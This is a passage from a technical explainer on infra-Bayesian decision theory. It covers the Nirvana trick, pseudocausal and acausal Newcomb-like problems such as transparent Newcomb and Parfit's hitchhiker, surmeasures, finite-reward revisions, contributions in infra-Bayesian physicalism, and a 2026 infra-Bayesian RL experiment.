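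Kosoy agreed in the same interview that she had introduced the infinite reward as something "ad hoc". She and Appel later noticed that the minimum over an empty set is also infinity. If a hypothesis rules out an event by leaving Murphy no options there, a maximin agent automatically assigns that event infinite value. On that reading, ruling out a false prediction and rewarding it with Nirvana are the same operation.

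None of this answers the complaint that someone still had to supply the assumption that Omega is accurate. Kosoy replied that the important test is whether an agent can learn to do well. According to her, a classical reinforcement learner reaches the best reward in the repeated version of the original Newcomb's problem, but not in every repeated game of that general kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal, although she conceded that the proof sets a standard for agents and does not supply a particular algorithm. The result is a good reason to take infra-Bayesianism seriously, but a weak defence of Nirvana itself, since an agent can learn the same hypotheses in the form of belief functions without Nirvana.

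## Cases where a false prediction cannot be exposed

In every problem so far, a false prediction left the agent some chance of acting against it and reaching Nirvana. Making Newcomb's opaque box transparent can remove that chance.

### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. One box holds 1. Omega puts 100 in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the 100 inside. Otherwise, Omega leaves it empty. One-boxing still means taking only the box that may hold 100.

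A policy now has to cover two observations, a full box and an empty one, so there are four policies. Against an Omega that never errs, an agent that would one-box on a full box sees a full box and gets 100. Otherwise it sees an empty box and gets at most 1. We will call "one-box if full, two-box if empty" the good policy. It is the safest way to earn the 100, because it also collects the 1 if an empty box appears.

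An updateless agent can choose to one-box before looking, and it does better than agents that decide after looking. When the box is full, two-boxing pays 101 and one-boxing pays 100, so a causal agent would take both boxes, and Omega therefore leaves the box empty. Evidential decision theory gives no answer when Omega is perfect, because two-boxing on a full box then has probability zero and the agent cannot condition on it. If Omega errs occasionally, the evidential agent can do the calculation, but it would also take both boxes because it already sees the 100.

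Kosoy and Appel's recipe of hard-coding each policy gives this table, with N for the value of Nirvana:

| Agent's policy | Predicted: one-box always (box full) | Predicted: good policy (box full) | Predicted: two-box if full, one-box if empty (box empty) | Predicted: two-box always (box empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box always | 100 | 100 | 0 | N | 0 |
| Good policy | 100 | 100 | N | 1 | 1 |
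| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | N | N | 0 | N | 0 |
| Two-box always | N | N | N | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary Newcomb, every cell with a false prediction held N. Here some of those cells hold ordinary payoffs, and the 1 in the second row causes the problem. Murphy hard-codes "two-box always", so the box is empty. An agent following the good policy two-boxes when it sees an empty box, as the hard-coded policy also would. The two policies differ only on a full box, which the agent never sees, so it gets 1 and cannot prove Omega wrong.

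The policy that would earn the agent 100 therefore ties with always two-boxing, so maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Raising N does not help, because N does not appear in that cell.

The belief function for this problem fails the pseudocausality condition at the same place. Its only outcome for the good policy is a full box and a payoff of 100, and its only outcome for "two-box always" is an empty box and a payoff of 1. But an agent with the good policy could also have produced the history "empty box, takes both", so the condition requires that history to be in the good policy's set too. Adding it lets Murphy reduce the agent's guaranteed payoff from 100 to 1.

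Kosoy's claim on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves all the paradoxes of this kind therefore needs qualifying, at least for hypotheses built from ordinary environments. The sceptic who wanted to cross out false predictions by hand went further. He thought transparent Newcomb was not an edge case, and that it showed the trick only gives back what the modeller put in. The table suggests otherwise, because the modeller put in an Omega that is always right and the agent still allowed for one that was wrong.

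### A predictor that errs one time in a hundred

A small amount of noise makes the problem pseudocausal. Suppose Omega's prediction is perfect, but 1% of the time Omega fills a box it meant to leave empty, or the reverse. An agent with the good policy then sometimes sees a full box even if Omega predicted that it would two-box, and the agent contradicts that prediction by one-boxing.

Three values decide the choice:

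- The good policy, correctly predicted, is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01.
- Always two-boxing, correctly predicted, is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2.00.
- The good policy, mispredicted as "two-box always", is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N = 0.99 + 0.01N.

Murphy gives the good policy the smaller of the first and third values.

| N | Worst case for the good policy | Worst case for always two-boxing | Choice |
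|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.49 | 2.00 | Two-box always |
| 101 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 2.00 | Good policy |
| 9,802 or more | 99.01 | 2.00 | Good policy |

In ordinary Newcomb, any N above 1 is enough to produce the right choice, but here N has to exceed 101, the largest ordinary payoff. If Omega predicted "two-box always", the two policies give the same result whenever the box is empty. They differ only when noise fills the box, in which case one-boxing yields N and two-boxing yields 101. The error rate multiplies both amounts equally, so the threshold is the same for every positive error rate.

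The threshold for the correct value does depend on the error rate. If Omega errs with probability e, the agent values the good policy correctly only if N is at least

1 + 99(1 − e)/e.

This is 9,802 for an error rate of 1% and 98,902 for 0.1%, and it grows without limit as Omega improves. A better predictor makes the problem harder for an agent with a finite Nirvana because it gives the agent fewer chances to expose a false prediction.

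An infinite N meets both thresholds at any positive error rate, however small. But at an error rate of exactly zero, the good policy's worst-case value drops to 1, from nearly 100.

### Exploration

Kosoy and Appel offered two ways to deal with a perfect Omega without giving up sets of environments. One makes the agent slightly unreliable. The agent has an intended policy and always knows what it intended, but on each round a coin may reverse its action. This is a form of exploration, which in reinforcement learning means trying an action other than the one the agent currently thinks best. Omega predicts the intention and knows how the coin will land. If the coin will reverse the agent's action, Omega does the opposite of what it would otherwise do with the box. Nirvana follows if the agent's intention, given what it sees, differs from the intention Omega predicted.

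Suppose the agent intends the good policy and Murphy hard-codes "two-box always". On most rounds, the box is empty and the agent gets 1. On an exploration round, Omega expects the coin to reverse the predicted intention to two-box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box. The coin makes it reach for both boxes, but its intention has contradicted the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana. Murphy therefore avoids this environment.

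With exploration on 1% of rounds, the good policy is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 if Omega predicts it correctly. The agent gets 0 in rounds where Omega leaves the box empty and the coin makes it one-box when it intended to two-box. An agent that always intends to one-box does slightly better, at 99.01, because it sees an empty box only when the coin is about to make it take both.

The repair works, but it changes the problem. The agent gives up about 1% of its earnings and must know its own intentions reliably enough for Nirvana to depend on that knowledge. Omega now responds to a coin as well as to a policy.

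### An infinitesimal chance of Nirvana

The second repair changes the mathematics and leaves the agent's behaviour alone. It starts from the sudden drop in value at an error rate of zero. Suppose the agent knows only that Omega's error rate is above 0 and at most 1%. Kosoy and Appel's theory requires sets of environments to include their own limits, so the modeller has to add the environment with a perfect Omega, which the others approach as the error rate shrinks. If the agent has the good policy but Omega predicted that it would two-box, every environment with an error rate above 0 has infinite value, but the limit, which Murphy can choose, is worth 1.

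If the modeller removes Nirvana before taking limits, the bad case does not return. The good policy's set then contains only distributions in which the box is full with probability 1 − e and empty with probability e, and their limit is correctly a box that is certainly full. Murphy should therefore be able to use a limit only if it comes from cases without Nirvana. But the resulting belief function is still not pseudocausal, so no set of ordinary environments can represent it.

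Kosoy and Appel solve this by recording whether Nirvana is possible separately from how probable it is. A surmeasure consists of an ordinary measure and a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive weight must be labelled "possible". One with zero weight may also be labelled "possible", and its weight then counts as 0+, a positive infinitesimal. Any possible Nirvana gives the agent infinite value.

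In transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, an agent with the good policy now has two possible histories in the environment that hard-codes "two-box always". With probability 1, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes. With probability 0+, the box is full and the agent one-boxes, which leads to Nirvana and makes the expected value infinite. Murphy therefore has to predict the good policy correctly, and the agent expects 100. An agent that always two-boxes matches the hard-coded prediction in both histories, so it still expects 1.

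Limits can no longer remove Nirvana, because surmeasures come with a new notion of distance. Let d be the ordinary distance between two measures m₁ and m₂, let b₁ and b₂ be their constants, and let γ be a number below 1. The new distance is

max(d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂|, γᵗ),

where t is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that one of them labels possible and the other impossible. If γ is 0.9 and t is 2, the distance is at least 0.81, however small the probability of Nirvana is. A sequence of cases with a chance of Nirvana therefore cannot approach a case with none. Kosoy and Appel proved that adding every missing limit under this distance produces exactly the surmeasures.

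A causal hypothesis that uses surmeasures is called surcausal. The first translation theorem covered pseudocausal hypotheses, and a second covers acausal ones. Adding Nirvana to any acausal hypothesis, with 0+ wherever Nirvana's probability would be zero, makes the hypothesis surcausal, and removing Nirvana recovers the original. Sets of environments can therefore represent every acausal problem, as long as the environments may include infinitesimal probabilities.

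In theory this is a complete repair, but it gives up one of Nirvana's advantages. With ordinary environments, the modeller had to say how an action could reveal Omega's error, whereas with surmeasures a situation that has no real chance of occurring is enough. For readers who find that artificial, Kosoy and Appel also suggest keeping the acausal belief function and using no Nirvana at all. The agent then values either policy that one-boxes on a full box at 100, and the others at 1 or 0.

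### Which problems are pseudocausal

The classification of the standard problems depends on whether a mispredicted agent could ever act against the prediction. The chances below assume that the agent follows the best policy and that Omega makes the false prediction that would hurt it.

| Problem | How the agent exposes the prediction | Chance | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb | One-boxes although the box is empty | 1 | Pseudocausal |
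| Death in Damascus | Does something Death did not predict | 1 | Pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses when the demand arrives | 0.9 | Pseudocausal |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays when asked | 0.5 | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, 1% error | One-boxes on a box filled by mistake | 0.01 | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, no error | Cannot, as it never sees a full box | 0 | Acausal |

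In XOR blackmail, a demand means that either the house has termites or the recipient will pay, but not both. The 0.9 comes from assuming that one house in ten has termites. If termites cost 100 and the demand is for 1, a refuser whom the predictor reads correctly loses 10 on average, all of it to termites. A payer whom it reads correctly loses the same 10, plus 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the house is sound and the demand arrives, for an average loss of 10.9. If the predictor mistakes a refuser for a payer, the demand arrives with probability 0.9 and refusing leads to Nirvana. If it mistakes a payer for a refuser, the demand arrives with probability 0.1 and paying leads to Nirvana. Murphy avoids both errors, so the agent compares −10 with −10.9 and refuses.

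In Kosoy and Appel's version of Death in Damascus, a victim trying to avoid the city where Death waits can buy a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the coin costs 0.1. Going straight to either city guarantees only 0, because Murphy predicts the choice correctly. Buying the coin guarantees an expected 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If Death predicted anything other than the purchase, buying the coin immediately contradicts that prediction.

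According to Kosoy and Appel, a perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. A false prediction then puts the agent in that situation, where it can act and prove the prediction wrong. The trouble comes when the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about, as when it leaves 1 behind in front of a full box. In that case, a false prediction keeps the agent out of the good situation, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong.

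Transparency alone therefore does not defeat the trick. Suppose Omega fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. An agent that would do so, giving up the 1, never has to, because it finds the box full and can take both for 101. If Murphy hard-codes the prediction "two-box always", the box is empty, the agent one-boxes, and Nirvana follows. The trick therefore gives the right choice even with a perfect Omega. Strictly speaking, this version is acausal too, because an agent that always two-boxes could also produce the history "full box, takes both", which its own set leaves out. But adding that history changes nothing, because Murphy would rather give such an agent 1 than 101.

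Kosoy and Appel left the absent-minded driver out of the classification because their theory assumes that the agent remembers its whole history. In this puzzle, a driver cannot tell whether he has already passed a junction.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a man stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. The problem has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. Reaching town is good for him, and paying makes that outcome slightly worse. If she wrongly predicts that he won't pay, he dies in the desert before he can show that she was wrong.

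One reader tried to work through the problem with the infra-Bayesian update rule. He considered two environments, one in which the driver predicted that the man would pay and one in which she predicted that he would not. Once the man is in town, the second environment looks logically impossible, so the reader wondered whether it should count as infinitely good, just as the minimum over an empty set is infinite. But then refusing to pay would lead to Nirvana in both environments, which could not be right.

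Appel located the mistake in the update, which treated an environment that gave the observation no probability as infinitely good. Such an environment should instead keep a scale of 0 and a constant equal to the utility of what would have happened otherwise. Here that is death in the desert, which has utility 0. Murphy can therefore still choose this environment, and its value is 0 whatever the man does.

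Appel then worked through a driver who is right 99% of the time, with 0.5 for being alive and keeping the money, 0.4 for being alive and having paid, and 0 for being dead. Without Nirvana, paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the man pays. With Nirvana, the values are:

| Man's policy | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01N |
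| Refuse | 0.99N | 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst cases are 0.396 and 0.005, which are both correct. If N is 1, they are 0.01 and 0.005. The man still pays, but Appel thought the two numbers suspiciously close and warned that a slightly different problem would produce the wrong decision. Suppose the man gives equal weight to another hypothesis, on which nobody predicted anything and paying costs him 0.1. He should still pay, because the true advantage of paying under the first hypothesis, 0.391, outweighs that cost, but he refuses because the calculated advantage is only 0.005.

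The reader objected that Nirvana was supposed to be infinite, and Appel agreed that any chance of exposing a false prediction, however small, is enough if the reward is infinite. If the reward is finite, the chance has to be large enough to matter.

If the driver predicts perfectly, no reward is large enough to help. A man who would pay can still die in the desert because of a false prediction, so his worst case is 0, the same as for a man who would refuse. When the reader asked whether this version was unsalvageable, Appel answered that it was a perfectly good acausal problem, in which the man compares 0.4 with 0 and pays, but it cannot be faithfully translated into a set of ordinary environments.

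### Is this a fair limit?

Any decision theory fails on some sufficiently contrived problems. Yudkowsky's example was an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. Someone can invent a predictor that rewards exactly this habit, but that does not make the habit rational. Decision theorists therefore need a criterion for which problems are a fair test, and Kosoy has proposed making pseudocausality part of it.

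Kosoy argued that a learner, which holds many hypotheses, should discard any hypothesis its observations contradict and act on the rest. But in some acausal problems, the best policy requires acting on a hypothesis even after an observation has contradicted it. In one version of counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega never asks for money but still rewards agents that would pay if asked. The best policy therefore includes paying if asked, but a request would show that this description of Omega is false, and the agent would then have no reason to pay. Kosoy commented that an agent can be "too updateless". She was willing to give up some consistency between an agent's earlier plans and its later choices to keep hypotheses learnable, though she called the question debatable and left room for a weaker criterion.

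The sceptic answered that learning agents ought to learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible, but she had no proof.

Kosoy's argument is convincing for the Omega that never asks, but less convincing for transparent Newcomb. There, the hypothesis rules out a full box in front of an agent that would take both boxes. An agent with the good policy sees a full box in every round, as the hypothesis predicts, so it never has to act on an observation that the hypothesis rules out. Kosoy later said that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a successor theory in which an agent can one-box in a repeated version of this problem.

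Another commenter attributed the failure to what infra-Bayesian agents represent. In the commenter's view, these agents look for actions that do well across a set of distributions, whereas functional decision theory is based on what follows logically from a program's output. Someone replying in the same thread partly agreed, since an agent can use only beliefs in a form it could learn and cannot start from a complete list of logical relationships. But they denied that the agent treats its environment as a black box. They argued that its hypotheses reflect the structure of the problem, so learning them should take much less data than trying policies one by one.

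## Versions with a finite reward or no Nirvana

Nirvana's infinite value causes most of its technical problems in the 2020 theory. In April 2021, Appel published a revision in which Nirvana is worth no more than the best ordinary outcome. He called the 2020 post on belief functions "somewhat embarrassing" and complained of its "profusion of technical machinery and conditions and hacks". He attributed these to writing the post as soon as he could instead of waiting for the theory to become elegant.

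### Nirvana worth the maximum

In the revision, utilities run from 0 to 1. Appel starts with a pseudocausal belief function Θ and adds a Nirvana state, which the agent enters if it departs from the predicted history and then never leaves. Call the resulting belief function Θ′. For any utility function U, let U′ equal 1 on every history that contains Nirvana and equal U on all the others. Appel proved that Θ′ is causal and that, for every policy π,

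worst-case value of U′ under Θ′(π) = worst-case value of U under Θ(π).

The agent therefore values every policy as it did before, and a set of ordinary environments can represent its problem. Because no value is infinite, the special rules about negative weights and updating are no longer needed.

Appel also found that Nirvana appears even if nobody adds it. Suppose Ingrid describes Newcomb's problem from the outside, as a set of complete histories. In one history she takes one box and gets 100, and in the other she takes both and gets 1. Dividing the payoffs by 200 gives utilities of 0.5 and 0.005. She evaluates a policy by updating on the fact that she follows it. An infra-Bayesian update moves the value of excluded histories into a constant, and here Appel gives those histories the maximum value, 1.

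| Ingrid updates on | "One box, gets 100" | "Both boxes, gets 1" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.5 | 1 (excluded) | 0.5 |
| Two-boxing | 1 (excluded) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The Nirvana trick would give the same numbers, but these come from an update Ingrid would use anyway. Appel concluded that the trick had gone from looking like a hack to looking like "a very boring triviality". This is a better defence of Nirvana than the ones he and Kosoy had in 2020, although it relies on giving excluded histories the best possible value. An ordinary Bayesian would instead drop those histories and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

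The difference matters when an agent is nearly sure of what it will do. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent believes that it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its hardware. An evidential agent treats the action as evidence of damage, so it avoids the action and never finds out whether the belief was true. Suppose the agent expects to take this action with probability 1% and its usual action with probability 99%, and the actions have utilities of 0 and 0.5. An evidential agent compares 0 with 0.5 and takes the usual action. Under Appel's update, the unusual action is worth 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the usual one 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, so the agent takes the unusual action. The hypothesis that assigned this action a low probability then loses weight.

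Appel compared this behaviour to that of proof-based agents that take any action they can prove they won't take. As with those agents, defying a forecast is sensible only if the forecast is about the agent's choice and the action is not harmful in itself. Appel relies on the rest of the prior as a safeguard, since the agent defies one hypothesis only if the action is not terrible under its other hypotheses.

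### How much a finite Nirvana can correct

A reward of 1 does not deter every false prediction. Appel's example is a dead agent judged by the Egyptian god Anubis. Anubis decides whether to admit the agent to a good afterlife or have it devoured based only on what he predicts it would do in an afterlife situation that has a probability of 1%. If he predicts falsely, the agent could lose nearly everything but has only a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana.

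There are two ways to repair this. Anubis's prediction could have less influence on his verdict, or the agent's ordinary utilities could be smaller compared with Nirvana. Appel combined the two in a condition with a parameter x between 0 and 1. If Omega predicts one policy and the agent follows another, then

chance of contradicting the prediction ≥ x × distance.

The distance here is between the probabilities that Omega's false prediction produces and the nearest probabilities that a correct one would produce. Appel measures it as the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If the condition holds and no ordinary utility exceeds x, the agent can allow for false predictions without changing the value of any policy.

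Here is the condition for four familiar problems, using the false prediction that is hardest to deter in each:

| Problem | Chance of contradicting it | Distance | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transparent Newcomb, 1% error | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1/99 |
| Transparent Newcomb, no error | 0 | 1 | None |

In counterfactual mugging, Nirvana has to be worth twice the best ordinary outcome. In transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, it has to be worth 99 times the best ordinary outcome, which is 9,999 if that outcome pays 101. This is slightly more than the 9,802 the agent needed for its actual payoffs, because Appel's condition covers every utility function in the range. If Omega never errs, no finite reward is enough.

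Delay also weakens a finite reward. In reinforcement learning, Nirvana would most naturally give a reward of 1 at every step forever, and an agent that discounts the future values those rewards less the later they start. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, Nirvana is worth 0.37 of the maximum if it begins after 100 steps, and 0.00004 if it begins after 1,000. For any fixed delay, a patient enough agent still values Nirvana highly. Appel left open what happens if Omega's mistakes are revealed later and later as the agent becomes more patient.

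### Possibilities that depend on the policy

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 theory already included a version that needs no reward. The agent keeps a set S of policy-dependent environments, and for each policy π the belief function Θ(π) contains the distributions those environments produce when the agent follows π. Their "Maximin UDT" theorem, which connects the theory to UDT, uses this construction. By this theorem, for every utility function, the agent's best policies are exactly those with the best worst case over S.

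Murphy still chooses an environment, but he can no longer choose what Omega predicts. Suppose Ingrid knows only that Omega's error rate in ordinary Newcomb is either 1% or 10%. One-boxing is worth 99 at the 1% rate and 90 at the 10% rate, while two-boxing is worth 2 and 11 respectively. Murphy picks the 10% rate against a one-boxer and the 1% rate against a two-boxer, so Ingrid compares 90 with 2 and takes one box. The only false predictions in her calculation are Omega's real errors, which have their ordinary payoffs.

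The theorem relies on the condition that late changes to a policy have little effect on the probabilities of the next observation. For any tolerance, however small, there must be a time n such that the probabilities of the next observation under any two policies that agree up to n differ by at most that tolerance. This condition excludes an Omega that fills the box only for an agent that will one-box forever.

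The same n has to work for every environment in S. An Omega that looks 10 rounds ahead meets the condition, and so does one that looks 1,000 rounds ahead. But a set with one Omega for every number of rounds has no common n, so the theorem does not cover it. A finite set always qualifies if each of its environments meets the condition.

This is the simplest way to handle a known predictor, and it gets transparent Newcomb right even when Omega is a perfect predictor. But the agent has to start with a hypothesis that refers to its whole policy, which an ordinary environment cannot do.

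### Probability that disappears

The sceptic who wanted to cross out false predictions by hand had heard that Kosoy no longer needed the trick. Kosoy replied that Nirvana is unnecessary if the probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than 1. If the agent contradicts Omega's prediction, the model then assigns no probability to anything that could happen next, instead of sending the agent to a special state.

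In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) call such an object a contribution, which gives each outcome a weight of at least zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1. They use losses instead of utilities, so the agent prefers a lower expected loss and Murphy picks the contribution with the highest. Missing weight adds nothing to the loss. If a contribution has a total weight of 0.6 and every outcome has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.6.

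If all the weight disappears, the expected loss is 0, the best possible score. A contribution with a total weight of 0.6 behaves exactly like an a-measure with a scale of 0.6 and a constant of 0.4. A false prediction therefore receives the same value as in Appel's revision, where Nirvana is worth 1. As Kosoy says, the modeller no longer needs to invent a state or attach a reward to it, but Murphy still avoids false predictions because they would give the agent the best possible score.

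Infra-Bayesian physicalism also uses contributions, but its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, without a built-in boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, including the agent's own decision procedure. On AXRP, Kosoy explained the basic idea of its counterfactuals. To consider what would follow if a program returned 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give every other output a probability of zero.

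In Newcomb's problem, the agent's belief might contain two distributions, along with their mixtures. In one, its program returns one-boxing and the box is full, and in the other, it returns two-boxing and the box is empty. If the agent supposes that its program returns one-boxing, the worst outcome Murphy can choose for it is a full box. Because the belief links the program's output to the box, the calculation never includes a false prediction.

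This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. If it instead had a single distribution giving each of 1,000 policies a probability of 0.001, supposing any one policy would remove 99.9% of the weight. Every policy would then have an expected loss of at most 0.001 and look almost perfect. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy gave this as one reason the theory cannot use ordinary probabilities, since selecting most policies "would produce 'Nirvana'".

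Her claim that the trick is unnecessary therefore depends on contributions, which an agent can use without adopting physicalism. Physicalism also requires that an agent never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, which roughly means that it cannot regard anything as worse than the destruction of everything. Kosoy has called this requirement's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

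Physicalist agents also differ from updateless ones in some problems. Kosoy gave two examples:

- An agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either button. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent might two-box, because it does not regard an agent that pressed the other button as really itself, and so considers that agent's choice unpredictable.
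- An agent sees a green or red light, presses a button and plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing at least one of the buttons, but the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to one-box on green and two-box on red. A physicalist agent might two-box on both, since a green light would make it doubt everything it had assumed about the world.

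### Newcomb's problem as a supra-POMDP

A later part of Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism applies contributions to repeated Newcomb problems. It uses a supra-POMDP, a model in which a hidden state changes in response to the agent's actions and Murphy chooses among the changes the model allows. In Gelb's construction, the state records a policy, which is Omega's prediction, together with what the agent has observed so far in the round. Each round works as follows:

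1. Murphy picks the policy that the state records.
2. If the agent's action agrees with that policy, the next observation has the probabilities that the problem specifies for an agent with that policy.
3. If the action disagrees, all the probability disappears, which Gelb interprets as a logical contradiction.
4. When the round ends, Murphy picks a policy for the next one.

In opaque Newcomb, Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to receiving $1,000,000 and a loss of 1 to receiving $1,000. A one-boxer has a loss of 0 whether or not Murphy predicts it correctly, while a two-boxer has a loss of 1 if Murphy predicts it correctly. The agent therefore one-boxes in any number of rounds.

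In transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, the losses are 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The good policy (one-box if full, two-box if empty) and "two-box always" both have a worst-case loss of 0.999, so they tie, as they did with Nirvana. Repeating the game does not help, because an agent can learn to do as well as this model allows while expecting an empty box in every round.

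Gelb's noisy version is more informative. With probability ε, Omega fills the box even though it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. The loss is now 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and about 0.999 for $1,000. In a single round, the good policy and "two-box always" tie again, at 0.999 × (1 − ε). Both have a loss of 0 when noise fills the box, because a two-boxer gets the best ordinary payoff and the good policy contradicts the prediction. A Nirvana worth 101 produced the same tie in the smaller game.

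Repetition breaks the tie, because a contradiction in any round removes the entire history from the calculation, including the losses from earlier rounds. With ε at 1%, the average loss per round when Murphy plays as well as he can is:

| Rounds | Good policy | Two-box always |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

Each false prediction gives the good policy another 1% chance to erase all its losses, so Murphy never gains by making more than about 100 of them. In a long game, their effect on the average loss disappears, and that average approaches 0.001, the loss a correctly predicted one-boxer should have. A finite reward that is too small for one round can therefore be large enough for a long game.

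Gelb's closing theorem generalises this to every Newcomb-like problem that meets a version of pseudocausality. The problem must have a best policy π\* such that, if π\* could have produced everything that happens under another policy, that other policy is equally good. This is weaker than the 2020 condition, which compared all pairs of policies. It covers, for example, the transparent problem in which Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. The 2020 definition classed that problem as acausal even though the trick solved it.

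If the condition holds, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest loss in the real problem as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that become optimal in the supra-POMDP also become optimal in the real problem. So if a learner has this supra-POMDP among its hypotheses and comes to do as well as that hypothesis allows, it also learns the right behaviour towards Omega. The theorem does not give a learning algorithm or the number of rounds a learner would need.

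### A program that plays Newcomb's problem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores a finite list of a-measures and updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule. Before each choice, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, some of which randomise, and picks the policy with the highest value.

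Their version of Newcomb's problem has 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If α is 1, the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. If α is 0.5, it guesses at random. The agent receives 10 whenever the predictor forecasts one-boxing, plus 1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

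11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent always chose the best policy, one-boxing when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below.

The agent did this without Nirvana. Aryal and colleagues put the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy into its model of the world, and they state that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The model calculates how often the predictor will forecast one-boxing directly from the agent's policy, as in the version where the possibilities depend on the policy. Murphy's choice also makes no difference, because all the a-measures in this model would give the same value for any given policy.

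The experiment therefore shows that the program correctly evaluates policies when it knows how the predictor responds to them. It does not test whether an agent can discover a predictor, or whether an imagined reward would lead it to one-box. An evidential agent with the same information would also switch to one-boxing at α = 0.55, since it values one-boxing at 10α and two-boxing at 1 + 10(1 − α). Aryal and colleagues argue that the evidential agent one-boxes for the wrong reason, but the results cannot distinguish its reasoning from the program's.

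The tests of worst-case choice used problems without a predictor. In one, the agent chose between two arms that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the chance of a risky world as unknown. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that had assumed the chance was 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 because of its caution, while a Bayesian agent that knew the odds fell short by 0.4.
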